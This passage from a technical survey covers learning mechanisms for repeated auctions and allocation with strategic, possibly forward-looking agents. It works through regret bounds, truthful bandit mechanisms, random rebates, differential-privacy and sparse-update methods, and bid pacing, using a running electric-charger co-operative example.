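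The ideal benchmark would be the best possible algorithm against this agent, but finding it is usually intractable. Wu and colleagues instead use a benchmark they describe as more modest, the reward that an operator who fully knows the model could earn from a myopic agent. They prove regret of order √T against this benchmark, up to logarithmic factors.

Their algorithm approaches this benchmark by making the agent behave almost myopically. If the operator waits ℓ rounds before using an observation, and no reward exceeds B in size, the agent will give up at most

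2Bγ^ℓ/(1 − γ)

in the current round to influence later ones, where γ is the weight of each round relative to the one before. With B equal to 1 euro, bringing this below a tenth of a cent takes a delay of 94 rounds if γ is 0.9, and 1,215 if γ is 0.99. For a fully patient agent, no delay is long enough.

### Which benchmark is fair

The two-night example shows how much the choice of benchmark matters.

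| Co-operative's situation | Expected revenue over two nights (euros) |
|---|---|
| Knows Ana's value and charges exactly that | 12.00 |
| Learns from a myopic Ana | 6.75 |
| Charges the best fixed price | 6.00 |
| Learns from a patient Ana | 4.50 |

With a patient Ana, the co-operative falls 7.50 euros short of what it would earn if it knew her value. Vanunts and Drutsa's theorem implies that no pricing algorithm could have avoided 6 euros of this loss. Only the other 1.50 euros comes from the co-operative's poor learning rule. The linear regret that Amin and colleagues prove for fully patient buyers also includes a loss that even a seller who knew the distribution could not avoid.

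The full-information benchmark is reasonable when agents are impatient, because algorithms can approach it. When agents are patient, a fairer benchmark seems to be an operator who knows the distribution of types but not each agent's type. The operator can learn the distribution from many agents' data, but a patient agent has no reason to reveal its type if the operator will use that information against it.

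*Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) reaches a related conclusion for two equally rational and patient players. Each chooses a learning algorithm, and in equilibrium neither can gain by switching to another. The benchmark is a player's *Stackelberg value*, the most it could earn by committing to a strategy and letting the other respond. A player who knows the game can always achieve this value in some equilibrium, but in some games a less informed opponent cannot achieve its own Stackelberg value in any equilibrium. This happens either because the informed player's behaviour reveals too little, or because the opponent cannot use what it learns without giving the informed player a reason to switch to an algorithm that reveals less.

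Ananthakrishnan and colleagues attribute the more optimistic results in earlier work to the assumption that at least one side is not fully rational. When both players start out uncertain, the one with less information can sometimes do better. This result does not apply directly to most of the work above, because their players choose algorithms simultaneously, while the operators in that work announce theirs first.

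All of these benchmarks measure the operator's loss, which can be a poor guide to what agents gain by lying. In Güçlü and colleagues' example of helpful manipulation, misleading the operator lowers both the agent's cost and the operator's regret, so lower regret does not imply honesty. A definition of near-truthfulness therefore has to limit separately what an agent can gain by lying over the whole horizon, as Kandasamy and colleagues' definition does.

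## The cost of learning what each agent should pay

An operator who learns would face a second obstacle even if every agent were honest. An agent's correct payment under a truthful mechanism depends on what would have happened if the agent had stayed away or bid less. When Ana pays 5 euros for a charging hour, the co-operative calculates that amount from Ben's report. If the reports leave out something that matters, the co-operative can learn it only by trying outcomes it would not otherwise choose.

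### A payment that depends on an unseen tap

Suppose the charger has a small screen that shows one advertisement an hour. Ana advertises her café and Ben his repair shop, and both care only about how many users tap their advertisement. At the start, each tells the co-operative what a tap is worth to them. Nobody knows how often users will tap either advertisement, and the co-operative sees taps only on the one it shows.

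Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins (2008) study this model, which was inspired by pay-per-click advertising, in *Characterizing Truthful Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms*. The mechanism picks one of k agents in each of T rounds and collects payments at the end. If the values were public, this would be a *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards and sees only the reward of the chosen option. Babaioff and colleagues require honesty to be each agent's best strategy for every pattern of taps, so that agents need no beliefs about tap rates and never regret having been honest.

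When an agent's type is a single number, truthfulness determines the payment up to a constant. If Ana would get C(x) taps by bidding x, and she bids b, she pays

b·C(b) − ∫ C(x) dx, taken from 0 to b.

In the example below, this means charging her, for each tap, the lowest bid that would have earned it.

Suppose there are only two hours, and the higher bidder gets the first. Ana's café is well known, so if she wins the first hour, she also gets the second. If Ben wins the first hour, Ana gets the second unless a user taps his advertisement. Ana bids 3 euros, Ben bids 2, and a user taps Ana's advertisement in both hours.

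If Ana had bid less than 2, the co-operative would have shown Ben's advertisement in the first hour. If a user had tapped it, Ana would have got no taps, so she should pay 2 euros for each of her two taps, or 4 in total. If nobody had tapped it, she would still have got the second tap, so she should pay only 2 euros. The co-operative can't tell which payment is right because it never showed Ben's advertisement.

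Charging 3 euros in both cases doesn't solve the problem. If a tap is worth 2.50 euros to Ana, she earns 2 euros by bidding honestly. If nobody would have tapped Ben's advertisement, she would have earned 2.50 euros by bidding below 2 euros.

### Why exploration has to ignore the bids

Babaioff and colleagues show that this problem severely restricts deterministic mechanisms. One restriction is that the allocation rule, which decides whose advertisement to show, must be *pointwise monotone*, meaning that an agent who raises its bid keeps every round it would have won at the lower bid. Suppose Ana lost a particular hour by raising her bid. Her payment at the higher bid would then depend on whether users would have tapped her advertisement in that hour, which the co-operative could not observe because it was showing someone else's.

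The rule must also separate exploration from the use of what it learns. A round is *influential* if a tap in it could change a later choice for some set of bids. A rule is *exploration-separated* if the bids have no effect on whose advertisement it shows in influential rounds. The two-hour rule is not exploration-separated, because the bids determine who gets the first hour, and a tap on Ben's advertisement in that hour can determine who gets the second.

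Suppose there are two agents and a deterministic rule that does not depend on the unit of currency and meets a mild technical condition. The rule has truthful payments that charge nothing to an agent with a value of zero if and only if it is pointwise monotone and exploration-separated. The proof generalises the two-hour example. If bids affect an influential round, an agent's payment can depend on a tap that the mechanism did not observe. Pointwise monotonicity ensures that this tap would change the agent's later allocation in the same direction at every lower bid, so its effects on the integral cannot cancel out.

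Exploration that ignores bids loses a lot of value. If a tap is worth twice as much to Ana as to Ben and users tap both advertisements equally often, each round given to Ben loses a fixed amount of value, so N exploration rounds lose an amount of order N. The tap rates estimated from these rounds are accurate to within about 1/√N, so the mechanism may then choose an advertisement that is worse by about that much for the rest of the horizon, which loses a further amount of order T/√N. The total loss is smallest when N is of order T^(2/3), which gives regret of the same order.

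An ordinary bandit algorithm keeps learning while it uses what it knows, and it soon stops showing advertisements that are clearly worse. Its regret is of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors, compared with T^(2/3) for an exploration-separated rule. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the ordinary algorithm's regret is 1,000 and the exploration-separated rule's is 10,000. The difference is even larger when one advertisement is clearly the best, since the ordinary algorithm's regret then grows only like log T, while the exploration-separated rule's still grows like a power of T. Babaioff and colleagues note that Nikhil Devanur and Sham Kakade independently found the T^(2/3) rate for lost revenue.

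With three or more agents, truthfulness requires slightly less. Raising its bid must not let an agent take over a round that influences its own later allocation. To extend the regret bound to this case, Babaioff and colleagues assume that changing one agent's bid never moves a round between two other agents. They leave open whether the bound holds without this assumption.

A simple mechanism matches the T^(2/3) rate, apart from logarithmic factors. It first shows every advertisement equally often, free of charge, for a period fixed in advance. It then multiplies each agent's taps by its bid and gives all remaining rounds to the agent with the highest score. If Ana bids 3 euros and gets 40 taps while Ben bids 2 and gets 50, their scores are 120 and 100. Ana wins and pays 2.50 euros for each later tap, the bid at which she would have tied with Ben. With two advertisers and a million rounds,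 the free period lasts about 30,000 rounds. The co-operative earns nothing during that period, but it never pays anything out.

### Charging the right amount on average

Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins (2010), in *Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation*, found a way to charge the right amount on average without calculating it. When values are positive, their mechanism works as follows:

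1. For each agent, it leaves the bid unchanged with probability 1 − μ and otherwise replaces it with a random lower bid.
2. It runs the allocation rule once, using the resulting bids.
3. It charges each agent its original bid for every unit it gets. If it lowered the agent's bid, it also pays a rebate of 1/μ times that charge.

The rebate replaces the integral in the payment formula, which is the area under C(x) up to the agent's bid. Multiplying the bid by the height of the curve at a random point gives this area on average. Since the mechanism takes this sample only with probability μ, it multiplies the result by 1/μ. Lowering bids also changes the allocation rule slightly, and the rebate must match the changed rule, so the mechanism treats a lowered bid as if the agent had submitted it and may lower it again.

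Suppose the co-operative used this method, with μ equal to 1%, in the original charging auction, where Ana, Ben and Chloe value the hour at 8, 5 and 3 euros. In most hours, Ana would pay 8 euros instead of 5. In about one hour in 270, the co-operative would lower her bid but she would still win, and she would receive 792 euros after paying for the hour. On average, she would pay just under 5 euros.

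In advertising, the method achieves regret of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors, if the allocation rule is monotone. UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm, is monotone only on average over the taps. If users would tap neither advertisement in the first hour and both in the second, an advertiser can do better by bidding low and losing the first hour. Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins therefore designed a rule that shows the advertisements in turn and drops one when the highest plausible estimate of its worth falls below the lowest plausible estimate of another's. With this rule, the mechanism makes honest bidding an advertiser's best strategy for every pattern of taps, on average over the mechanism's own random choices. The new rule is deterministic and pointwise monotone, so missing information about taps is what limits deterministic mechanisms. *Multi-parameter Mechanisms with Implicit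 Payment Computation* (2013), by the same three researchers, extends the method to agents whose type is more than one number.

An honest agent never pays more than its bid. An earlier construction by Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins also achieved the better rate on average, but it could charge an agent up to (4k)^T times its bid. With two agents and ten rounds, that limit is more than a billion times the bid.

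Even so, under the new method Ana pays 8 euros in most hours for something worth 8 to her, and gains nothing. Nearly all of her average gain of 3 euros comes from the one hour in 270 that leaves her 800 euros better off. If she ignores such rare events, the auction looks to her like one in which winners pay their own bids, and she does best to report slightly more than 5.

### What random payments do to the operator's account

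If the co-operative made a fresh random draw every hour, its annual income would typically be about 4,600 euros above or below average. If it had planned refunds equal to its average income, a reserve of 5,000 euros would barely cover the shortfall in a typical bad year. Reducing μ to 0.1% would cut the value lost through misallocated hours from about 2 cents an hour to 0.2 cents. But the payout to Ana would rise to nearly 8,000 euros, and the typical deviation in annual income to about 14,500 euros.

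The risk is much greater in the advertising problem, because agents bid only once and the mechanism makes a single draw for each of them. Suppose the horizon T is 10,000 hours and Ana bids 3 euros per tap and gets 1,000 taps. She would normally pay 3,000 euros. Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins set μ to 1/T, so with a probability of up to one in 10,000, the co-operative would instead owe her about 30 million euros.

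They acknowledge that revenue may be very low or negative when rebates are due, and suggest that an operator who runs many independent auctions faces less risk. The co-operative would need to run far more than 10,000 such auctions, each lasting over a year, before the average became a useful guide. The mechanism doesn't lose money in expectation, but this doesn't guarantee global budget balance for any particular operator.

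A larger μ reduces the payout. The loss from lowering bids is at most μT times the number of agents times the highest value, so μ can be as large as 1/√T without changing the √T rate. In the example, μ would then be 1% and the payout about 300,000 euros, which is still 100 times what Ana normally pays. The payout would also be up to 100 times as likely as before.

*Single-Call Mechanisms* (Wilkens and Sivan, 2010) proves that this trade-off is the best possible in the worst case among methods that turn any monotone allocation rule into a truthful mechanism while running the rule only once. For a given probability, above about 37%, of leaving all bids unchanged, no such method has a lower variance of payments relative to bids or a smaller maximum payment. The same is true for a given guarantee on welfare or revenue. A method designed for one particular rule might do better. Babaioff, Kleinberg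 and Slivkins conjecture that the trade-off is also optimal for bandit mechanisms, and ask how much welfare a mechanism must lose if it cannot pay rebates.

Wilkens and Sivan were interested in such methods because small errors in an operator's estimates can make an otherwise truthful auction untruthful. Suppose the charger's screen has two positions, and users tap an advertisement 10% of the time at the top and 8% of the time at the bottom. The co-operative wrongly believes that the rate at the bottom is 5%. A tap is worth 3 euros to Ana, and Ben bids 2. The co-operative correctly puts Ana at the top, but it overestimates how much Ben loses by being at the bottom and charges her 1 euro a tap. She then earns an average of 20 cents per showing. If she bids less than 2 euros, she gets the bottom position free and earns 24 cents. With the right estimate, she would pay 40 cents a tap and earn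 26 cents at the top, so she would have no reason to lie.

For VCG payments, Wilkens and Sivan propose a different method that also works when types are more complicated than a single number. The mechanism ignores each agent with a small probability γ and chooses the best outcome for the rest. It pays each remaining agent the value that the others get from that outcome, and charges each ignored agent (1 − γ)/γ times the value that the others get. On average, these payments are close to the VCG ones.

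The table applies both methods to the charging auction, with a 1% chance of changing or ignoring each member's bid.

| Method | Co-operative's balance in most hours (euros) | Rare events | Average balance (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG, calculated from reports | +5 | None | +5 |
| Lowering bids | +8 | Pays Ana 792 in about one hour in 270 | About +5 |
| Ignoring members | −16 | Collects between 490 and 784 in about one hour in 34 | About +5 |

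Under the second method, the co-operative normally pays Ben and Chloe 8 euros each because Ana gets the hour. It recovers the money by occasionally charging a member it has ignored. If that member is Ben, he owes 792 euros for an hour he would not have won anyway. He benefits from taking part only on average, and the co-operative may struggle to collect the money its budget depends on.

### When agents learn their own values

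The mechanisms above work only if agents know what a tap is worth. When agents learn their values only through use, as in the model of Kandasamy and colleagues, the operator has to learn those values from the agents' reports to imitate VCG.

Kandasamy and colleagues measure how well it does this with *VCG regret*, which combines three losses relative to a VCG mechanism that knows all the values: the loss in total value, the agents' loss and the seller's loss. Payments only move money between the agents and the seller, so the loss in total value is the sum of the other two. Charging less reduces the agents' loss but raises the seller's by the same amount, so both can be small only if total payments are close to those of VCG.

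They prove that the largest of the three losses must grow at least as fast as T^(2/3), even if all agents report honestly. To charge Ana the right price for a charging hour, the co-operative has to know Ben's value, so it must sometimes give him the hour when Ana values it more. Suppose each of these trials loses 3 euros of value, and Ben's experience typically varies by 2 euros from one use to the next. After N trials, the estimate of his value is typically off by 2/√N euros. Over 10,000 hours, the sum of the lost value and the total pricing error is smallest with about 220 trials. Those trials lose about 670 euros of value, and the pricing error shifts about 1,340 euros between Ana and the co-operative. Over 80,000 hours, with the number of trials chosen the same way, both amounts are four times as large.

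This doesn't contradict the √T rate for advertising, which counts only lost value and not who ends up with the money. The settings also differ. In Kandasamy and colleagues' model, several agents can receive something in the same round, and each agent alone sees its own reward, so it can misreport in every round.

Their algorithm, VCG-Learn, matches the T^(2/3) rate for VCG regret, apart from logarithmic factors and terms that depend on the size of the problem. The operator chooses between two ways of learning. *Explore-then-commit* explores in separate rounds from those that use the results, while the *optimistic* version favours outcomes whose value could plausibly be high. The table shows how fast the bounds grow with T.

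| Bound over T rounds | Explore-then-commit | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's gain from lying | T^(2/3), whatever the others do | T^(2/3), if the others are honest |
| An honest agent's loss from taking part | T^(2/3) | T^(1/2) |
| VCG regret | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |

An operator that cares most about honest reports would choose explore-then-commit, while one that worries about members leaving might prefer the optimistic version. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the optimistic version's bound on an honest agent's total loss is 1,000, compared with 10,000 for explore-then-commit.

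A separate setting determines whether prices favour the agents or the seller while values are still uncertain. Favouring the seller multiplies the bound on an honest agent's loss by the number of agents, but does not change the rates for truthfulness or VCG regret. If the co-operative favours its members, it has to cover more of the cost of learning and may need a larger reserve.

The benchmark for VCG regret is VCG's revenue, not zero, so a mechanism can have low regret without balancing its budget. A mechanism that imitated VCG perfectly would still run a surplus in the charging auction and a deficit in the resale example.

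### A market that never resets

When today's allocation affects what is possible later, the operator also has to learn how the system changes. Leon and Etesami (2025), in *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Sequential Auctions under Unknown Environments*, model this as a *Markov decision process*, in which the system's current state and the operator's choice determine the probabilities of the next state. The operator knows neither these probabilities nor the bidders' values. Earlier work on learning VCG in such processes let the system return to a starting state after each episode, but in their model the system never resets.

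For a shared battery, the state could be the amount of stored energy. To charge Ana the dynamic VCG price, the co-operative has to know how well the others would do in the long run under the best policy without her. It never carries out that policy, so it has to evaluate it from data collected under other policies.

Leon and Etesami's algorithm deals with this by choosing only policies with enough randomness to keep exploring the whole system. It works in episodes of increasing length and changes the policy and payments only at the end of each one. Every episode begins with a waiting period, because the effects of the previous policy take time to fade.

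The lack of resets also makes lying more dangerous. An untruthful bidder can steer the system into a bad group of states, and many rounds may pass before the algorithm detects this and brings it back. To rule out permanent traps, Leon and Etesami assume that, whatever the operator does, the system has at least a fixed minimum probability of moving from any state to any other in a single round. A battery that takes several hours to fill would violate this assumption if each round lasted an hour.

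With high probability, the average loss per round in total value, and the average losses to the seller and the bidders, approach a level that the designer can make as small as desired. The learned mechanism also converges to one that is approximately efficient, truthful and individually rational. The guarantee on losses is weaker than one where the average loss goes to zero. If the seller still lost 1 cent a round, the total would reach 10,000 euros after a million rounds and keep growing in proportion to T.

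## Methods that keep agents nearly truthful during learning

A forward-looking agent lies when the later gain exceeds the immediate loss. Under the learned minimum price, Ana's immediate loss was zero. An operator can reduce the gain by limiting the effect of each report, and can increase the loss by occasionally using a rule under which false reports lose money. Most mechanisms that tolerate forward-looking agents do both.

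### Frozen prices and random checks

Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Dynamic Resource Allocation under Long-Term Cost Constraints*, consider an operator who gives a resource to at most one of K agents in each round. Agents draw new private values between 0 and 1 every round, from distributions the operator does not know. Serving an agent also uses up something everyone can measure, such as energy or staff time, and average use over the horizon must stay below a fixed limit. The operator wants to maximize total value within that limit, which applies to physical resources, not money. The operator charges the winners and never returns what it collects, so the mechanism is not designed to balance its budget.

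The standard tool for this problem is a *primal-dual* algorithm. It puts a shadow price on the limited input, raising the price when the input is used faster than the limit allows and lowering it when use is slower. In each round, it serves the agent with the highest reported value after subtracting the shadow cost of serving that agent.

Agents can exploit the adjustments. Suppose Ana and Ben have the same distribution of values, but their cars charge through separate cables, and each cable may carry current in only half of the hours. If Ana reports low values for a while, Ben gets every hour. The shadow price of his cable then rises, and the algorithm favours Ana in later hours.

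Dai and colleagues tested the standard algorithm on three simulated agents who valued each round 10% less than the one before. The agents chose their reports using Q-learning, which improves decisions through trial and error, over 1,000 trials of a 1,000-round game. They learned to over-report their values. Once everyone reports a similar high value, differences in cost largely decide who wins. Total value fell, and the operator left more of its resource budget unused.

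Their own mechanism changes the standard algorithm in four ways:

1. It divides the horizon into blocks of rounds, called epochs, and keeps the shadow price fixed within each one.
2. In most rounds, it charges the winner its own shadow cost plus the second-highest net report, where a net report is a reported value minus the shadow cost.
3. About once per epoch, at an unpredictable time, it picks an agent at random and offers the resource at a random price between 0 and 1. The agent gets it if its report is at least that price.
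4. It refuses any allocation that would break the resource limit.

If Ana reports 80 cents with a shadow cost of 20, and Ben reports 70 with a shadow cost of 30, their net reports are 60 and 40. Ana wins and pays 20 + 40 = 60 cents, the lowest report that would still have won. Lying therefore cannot improve her outcome in the current round, and it cannot change the shadow price until the next epoch.

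The random offers make lying costly immediately. If Ana's value is v and she reports r, she loses an average of (r − v)²/2 when she receives an offer, because she may buy at a price above her value or miss a price below it. With three members and epochs of 1,000 hours, her chance of receiving an offer in any hour is one in 3,000, so a 10-cent lie costs her less than 0.0002 cents per hour on average.

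That deters her only because she discounts the future. Suppose a better shadow price could gain her at most 1 euro an hour. If she values each hour 10% less than the one before, the tiny expected loss outweighs everything she could gain in later epochs, provided the next epoch is at least 149 hours away. If she discounts by only 1%, it would have to be nearly 1,800 hours away, which is longer than the whole epoch. Longer epochs would help, because the required wait grows only with the logarithm of their length.

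Dai and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists in which agents tell few large lies. In an epoch of length L, the number of reports that differ from the truth by more than 1/L grows only logarithmically with L. The proof requires costs to vary smoothly, so that small lies rarely change the winner. It does not rule out other equilibria in which agents lie more.

Freezing the shadow price slows learning. If T rounds are split into L equal epochs, lies near the ends of epochs add regret of order L, and slow price adjustments add regret of order T/√L. The sum is smallest when L is of order T^(2/3), and total regret is then also of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. For a million rounds, this means about 10,000 epochs of 100 rounds each.

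An algorithm that must handle arbitrary data cannot improve on this rate if it changes its prices so rarely. But nearly honest reports have more structure, because the agents' values come from fixed distributions. The operator can use past reports to work out who would have won at a new shadow price, and so forecast resource use in the next epoch. Dai and colleagues' improved algorithm looks for a shadow price that remains the best choice given the resource use forecast at that price. Its epochs double in length, so a million rounds need only about 20. Regret falls to order √T, again apart from logarithmic factors, which matches the best possible rate for honest agents.

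In the simulation, Q-learning agents learned to report nearly truthfully under both versions, and total value was much higher than under the standard algorithm. The √T version did slightly better than the other. The simulation is more informative about short horizons than the theorems are, because the theorems' constants are large. For three agents who discount by 10% a round, the explicit bound behind the T^(2/3) rate exceeds T until T is well over ten million. The constants also grow without limit as agents become more patient, so the theorems do not cover fully patient agents.

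### Limiting what one report can change

*Differential privacy* was developed to protect people whose records are in a database, but it can also limit how much a report influences later prices. A rule is η-differentially private if changing one person's data multiplies the probability of any result by at most e^η. If η is 0.01, a false report can raise the probability of a low price tomorrow from 20% to at most about 20.2%. A common relaxation lets the probability rise by a further small amount δ.

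*Learning Auctions with Robust Incentive Guarantees* (Abernethy, Cummings and colleagues, 2019) uses this property in repeated auctions of identical items. The seller keeps a running count of past bids, adds random noise to it, and runs the auction that would maximise revenue if the noisy count were the true distribution of values. This auction is truthful within the round even if the count is wrong. A bidder can therefore gain from a false bid only by changing the count that the seller uses in later rounds.

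Suppose a bidder takes part in at most k rounds and no value exceeds h. If everyone is honest from the next round on, her expected later utility U is between 0 and kh. Privacy limits how much one false bid can raise it:

U(false bid) ≤ e^η · U(honest bid) + δkh.

Abernethy and colleagues set δ to η/T. Since e^η − 1 is less than 2η when η is below 1, her gain is at most

2ηkh + (η/T)kh = khη(2 + 1/T).

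If a member uses the charger for 200 hours, values an hour at no more than 12 euros, and faces a rule with η = 0.001, she can gain at most about 4.80 euros from one false report. Reducing η to 0.0001 lowers this limit to about 48 cents, but the seller has to add about ten times as much noise, which makes its early prices worse.

This bound depends on how often bidders return, not on discounting, so it also covers patient bidders. If one bidder took part in every round, k would equal T, and the seller would need an η of order 1/T to keep that bidder's gain below a fixed amount. The noise would then outweigh the signal in the data. Amin and colleagues' lower bound for fully patient buyers shows that no pricing rule could avoid this problem.

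Bids can be far from values even when the gain from lying is limited, as the two-floor pricing rule showed. Abernethy and colleagues therefore designed a second mechanism, which has an equilibrium where every bid is close to the bidder's value. It sometimes runs an auction that strictly penalises false bids. It also makes allocations and payments private, because bidders could otherwise react to one another's past lies. Its guarantee assumes that the distribution of equilibrium bids changes little from one round to the next, and part of its revenue loss per round does not vanish as T grows.

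### From a small gain to no gain

If the penalty for lying is larger than the most an agent can later gain from the lie, honesty is exactly optimal. *Nash Incentive-compatible Online Mechanism Learning via Weakly Differentially Private Online Learning* (Huh and Kandasamy, 2024) uses this idea to choose among any finite set of mechanisms that are truthful within a round.

Their operator learns with Hedge, a standard algorithm that gives each candidate a probability proportional to e^(η × score). A candidate's score is the total it would have achieved on past reports, with each round contributing between −1 and 1. One false report changes a candidate's score by at most 2, so it changes any candidate's probability by a factor of at most e^(4η). Hedge is therefore private in each round without added noise.

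With probability λ, the operator instead runs a penalty mechanism, in which every false report costs the agent at least β on average. Let α be the agent's total weight on the present and future rounds relative to the present one, or the number of rounds she takes part in if that is smaller. On a scale where utility in one round is at most 1, honesty is optimal when the others are honest if

λβ ≥ 16ηα.

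The left side is the least an agent loses today by lying, and the right side is more than the agent can gain from the lie later. The proof works backwards from the last round, where a lie brings a penalty and no later benefit, so agents are honest. In the round before, a lie can only influence which mechanism the operator uses in the last round, and the penalty outweighs the gain from that influence. The same argument applies to each earlier round. The proof requires each round's choice to be private, but not the whole sequence of choices, because it considers one round at a time.

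The penalty is easy to build for posted prices. Suppose Ana is the only member who wants the late-night hour, and she values it at a whole number of euros from 0 to 12. The penalty mechanism draws a price at random from €0.50, €1.50 and so on up to €11.50. If she misstates her value by €1, exactly one of the 12 prices leads to the wrong decision, which costs her 50 cents, so the lie costs her about 4 cents on average.

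With such a small penalty, the condition requires the operator to learn extremely slowly. If the operator runs the penalty mechanism in 10% of hours and Ana discounts by 1% an hour, η must be about 0.0000002. If one price earns 1.20 euros an hour more than another, Hedge would then take about 51 million hours, or more than 5,000 years, to become three times as likely to choose the better price as the other. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a faster rule might also keep Ana honest, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

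When η and λ are tuned to the horizon, regret is of order

(log M + 1/β)√(αT),

where M is the number of candidate mechanisms. Regret is therefore sublinear whenever α grows more slowly than T. The logarithm allows an operator to tune many prices at once, since having a thousand times as many candidates adds only about 7 to log M. The method also works without money. When a government decides where to put mobile clinics, for example, the penalty mechanism can place them at neighbouring points and let residents use only the clinic nearest to their reported location. A resident who gives a false location may then have to walk further.

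### Learning from a few secret rounds

An operator can also limit influence by ignoring nearly all reports. In *Strategy-robust Online Learning in Contextual Pricing* (Huh and Kandasamy, 2025), a seller learns a pricing formula that depends on observable circumstances, such as the time of day and the weather. Buyers submit sealed bids before they see the price. Their *Sparse Update Mechanism* has three parts:

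- With probability q, the seller posts a random price, which makes a false bid costly.
- Otherwise, it uses a formula recommended by a learning algorithm.
- After each round, it secretly decides at random whether to pass the bid to that algorithm, and it does so only with a small probability s.

A bid that the seller discards has no effect on later prices. If the seller keeps each bid with probability s, a false bid can therefore raise a buyer's expected later utility by at most s times what the buyer would gain if the seller always kept it. A few reports still have a large effect, but buyers don't know which ones, whereas differential privacy keeps the effect of every report small.

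Huh and Kandasamy prove that in every Nash equilibrium, each bid differs from the buyer's value by at most q/4 of the highest possible value. This is stronger than proving that one equilibrium has this property, because the operator cannot choose which equilibrium the buyers play. The result allows values to follow any sequence, but it requires buyers to discount the future and the seller to know a limit on their patience. Buyers must also be unable to see each other's bids.

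The proof sets s to

(1 − γ)q³/(2048γ),

or to 1 if that is smaller, where γ is the largest weight that any buyer gives a round relative to the one before. With γ = 0.9 and q = 0.1, bids for an hour worth up to 12 euros would be within 30 cents of the truth, but the seller would learn from only about one round in 18 million. A less cautious proof might allow a larger share.

Regret has one term of order √T, up to a logarithmic factor, and another of order qT, so for any fixed q the seller keeps losing a small amount per round. This loss is partly due to limits on computing time. Huh and Kandasamy show that no efficient algorithm can learn the best formula of this kind with sublinear regret, even from honest bids, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

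### Safety margins when truthfulness has to be learned

All these methods start from an auction or posted price that is truthful within a round even if the operator knows nothing about the agents. An operator who pays people for information it cannot check cannot start this way, because the payments that make honesty optimal depend on how the agents' information is related.

*Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two people who label pictures as cats or tigers. Half the pictures show cats and half show tigers, looking at a picture takes effort worth 10 cents, and each person is right 90% of the time. The operator doesn't know the right answers, so it pays them based on whether their labels agree.

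If both labellers look and answer honestly, they agree 82% of the time. The cheapest scheme pays about 16 cents for agreement and charges the same for disagreement. On average, an honest labeller then earns 10 cents, which just covers the effort. A labeller who guesses without looking earns nothing, and one who looks and then lies loses money.

This scheme fails if the operator has overestimated the labellers' accuracy. If they are right only 80% of the time, they agree with each other 68% of the time and earn less than 6 cents for effort that costs them 10 cents, so they stop looking. The operator then collects worthless labels and uses them to set the next payments.

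Han and colleagues' mechanism, *DRAM* (Distributionally Robust Adaptive Mechanism), protects against this with a safety margin m. According to the operator's estimates, honest work must earn at least m more than the effort costs, lying at least m less than that cost, and guessing at least m less than zero. If no payment or charge exceeds κ, an error of d in the estimated probabilities changes an average payment by at most 2κd. Honesty therefore remains optimal whenever

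d ≤ m/(2κ).

In the labelling example, a margin of 2 cents requires paying 19.9 cents for agreement and charging 23.9 for disagreement. The scheme then works if the estimated probabilities are off by at most about 4 percentage points. An honest labeller earns 12 cents instead of 10, so the operator pays an extra 2 cents per label for this protection.

DRAM begins by comparing labels with true answers from an outside expert until its estimates are accurate enough for a margin to work. It then proceeds in epochs of doubling length. At the start of each epoch, it updates its estimates from all past reports, bounds their error, and sets the smallest margin that is provably safe for that error. After t rounds, the estimation error and the extra payment per label are both of order 1/√t. Over T rounds with N agents, the total paid above the cost of effort is of order N√T, up to logarithmic factors.

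With high probability, honesty is optimal for every agent in every round, as long as the others are honest. Han and colleagues also prove that no mechanism that stays truthful with high probability can have total extra payments of a lower order than N√T. Some situations look almost identical in the data but require different payments, and the operator has to pay enough to cover both.

The researchers simulated three labellers with accuracies of 68%, 70% and 72% over a million pictures, 1,000 times. Honest work was always the best strategy, by at least 0.07 in units where looking at a picture costs 0.30. However, the simulated labellers were programmed to be honest, and the researchers only calculated whether lying would have left them better off. The mechanism was also given accurate limits on the labellers' abilities, which an operator would have to guess. The opening phase lasted about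 100,000 pictures and, at the assumed 3.00 per expert answer, cost about a third as much as the labellers' effort over the whole million.

DRAM assumes that agents are myopic, but a patient labeller would have a reason to appear less accurate. Suppose one of the two 90%-accurate labellers deliberately gives the wrong answer for 22% of the pictures. The agreement rate falls to 68%, and the operator has to raise the payment for agreement from 16 cents to about 28 to cover the effort, even without a margin. If the labeller then became honest, it would earn almost 18 cents a picture instead of 10 until the operator corrected its estimate.

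### A spending controller facing a patient rival

A simple controller can resist manipulation even by a fully patient opponent if the aim is to protect the controller's user rather than to make the opponent honest. Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos (2026), in *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions*, study *bid pacing*, which advertising platforms use to spread a bidder's budget over many auctions. The software bids λ times the bidder's value and updates the multiplier λ after each auction:

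new λ = old λ + η(ρ − payment).

Here ρ is the target spending per round and η is now the step size. Engineers call this a proportional controller because the correction is proportional to the error. If the target is 20 cents, the step size is 0.01, and the bidder pays 60 cents in one auction, λ falls by 0.004. If the bidder pays nothing, λ rises by 0.002.

Adding up these updates gives the total spending over T rounds:

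ρT + (first λ − last λ)/η.

The controller therefore misses its spending target by at most the change in λ divided by the step size. If values are at most 1 and λ starts no higher than ρ, then λ never finishes below its starting point, so the bidder never overspends, whatever the rival does.

The rival can predict every bid the controller will make relative to its user's value, and might try to exploit the controller's slow reactions. Fikioris and colleagues compare the rival's result with what it could earn by committing to a bidding plan while the user responded optimally. Because the rival also has a budget, its best plan may have two phases. In one of their examples, a simple game rather than an auction, the rival can spend an average of 0.50 a round. The best unchanging plan earns 1 a round, but spending 3 in a sixth of the rounds and nothing in the others earns an average of 4/3.

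With a step size of order T^(−2/3), no strategy earns the rival more than this benchmark plus an amount of order T^(2/3). The result covers second-price auctions, and also first-price auctions when the controller's user can only bid a multiple of its value. It also requires the user's value to be either zero or not tiny compared with the rival's. Without this condition, the rival can sometimes gain an amount that grows almost in proportion to T.

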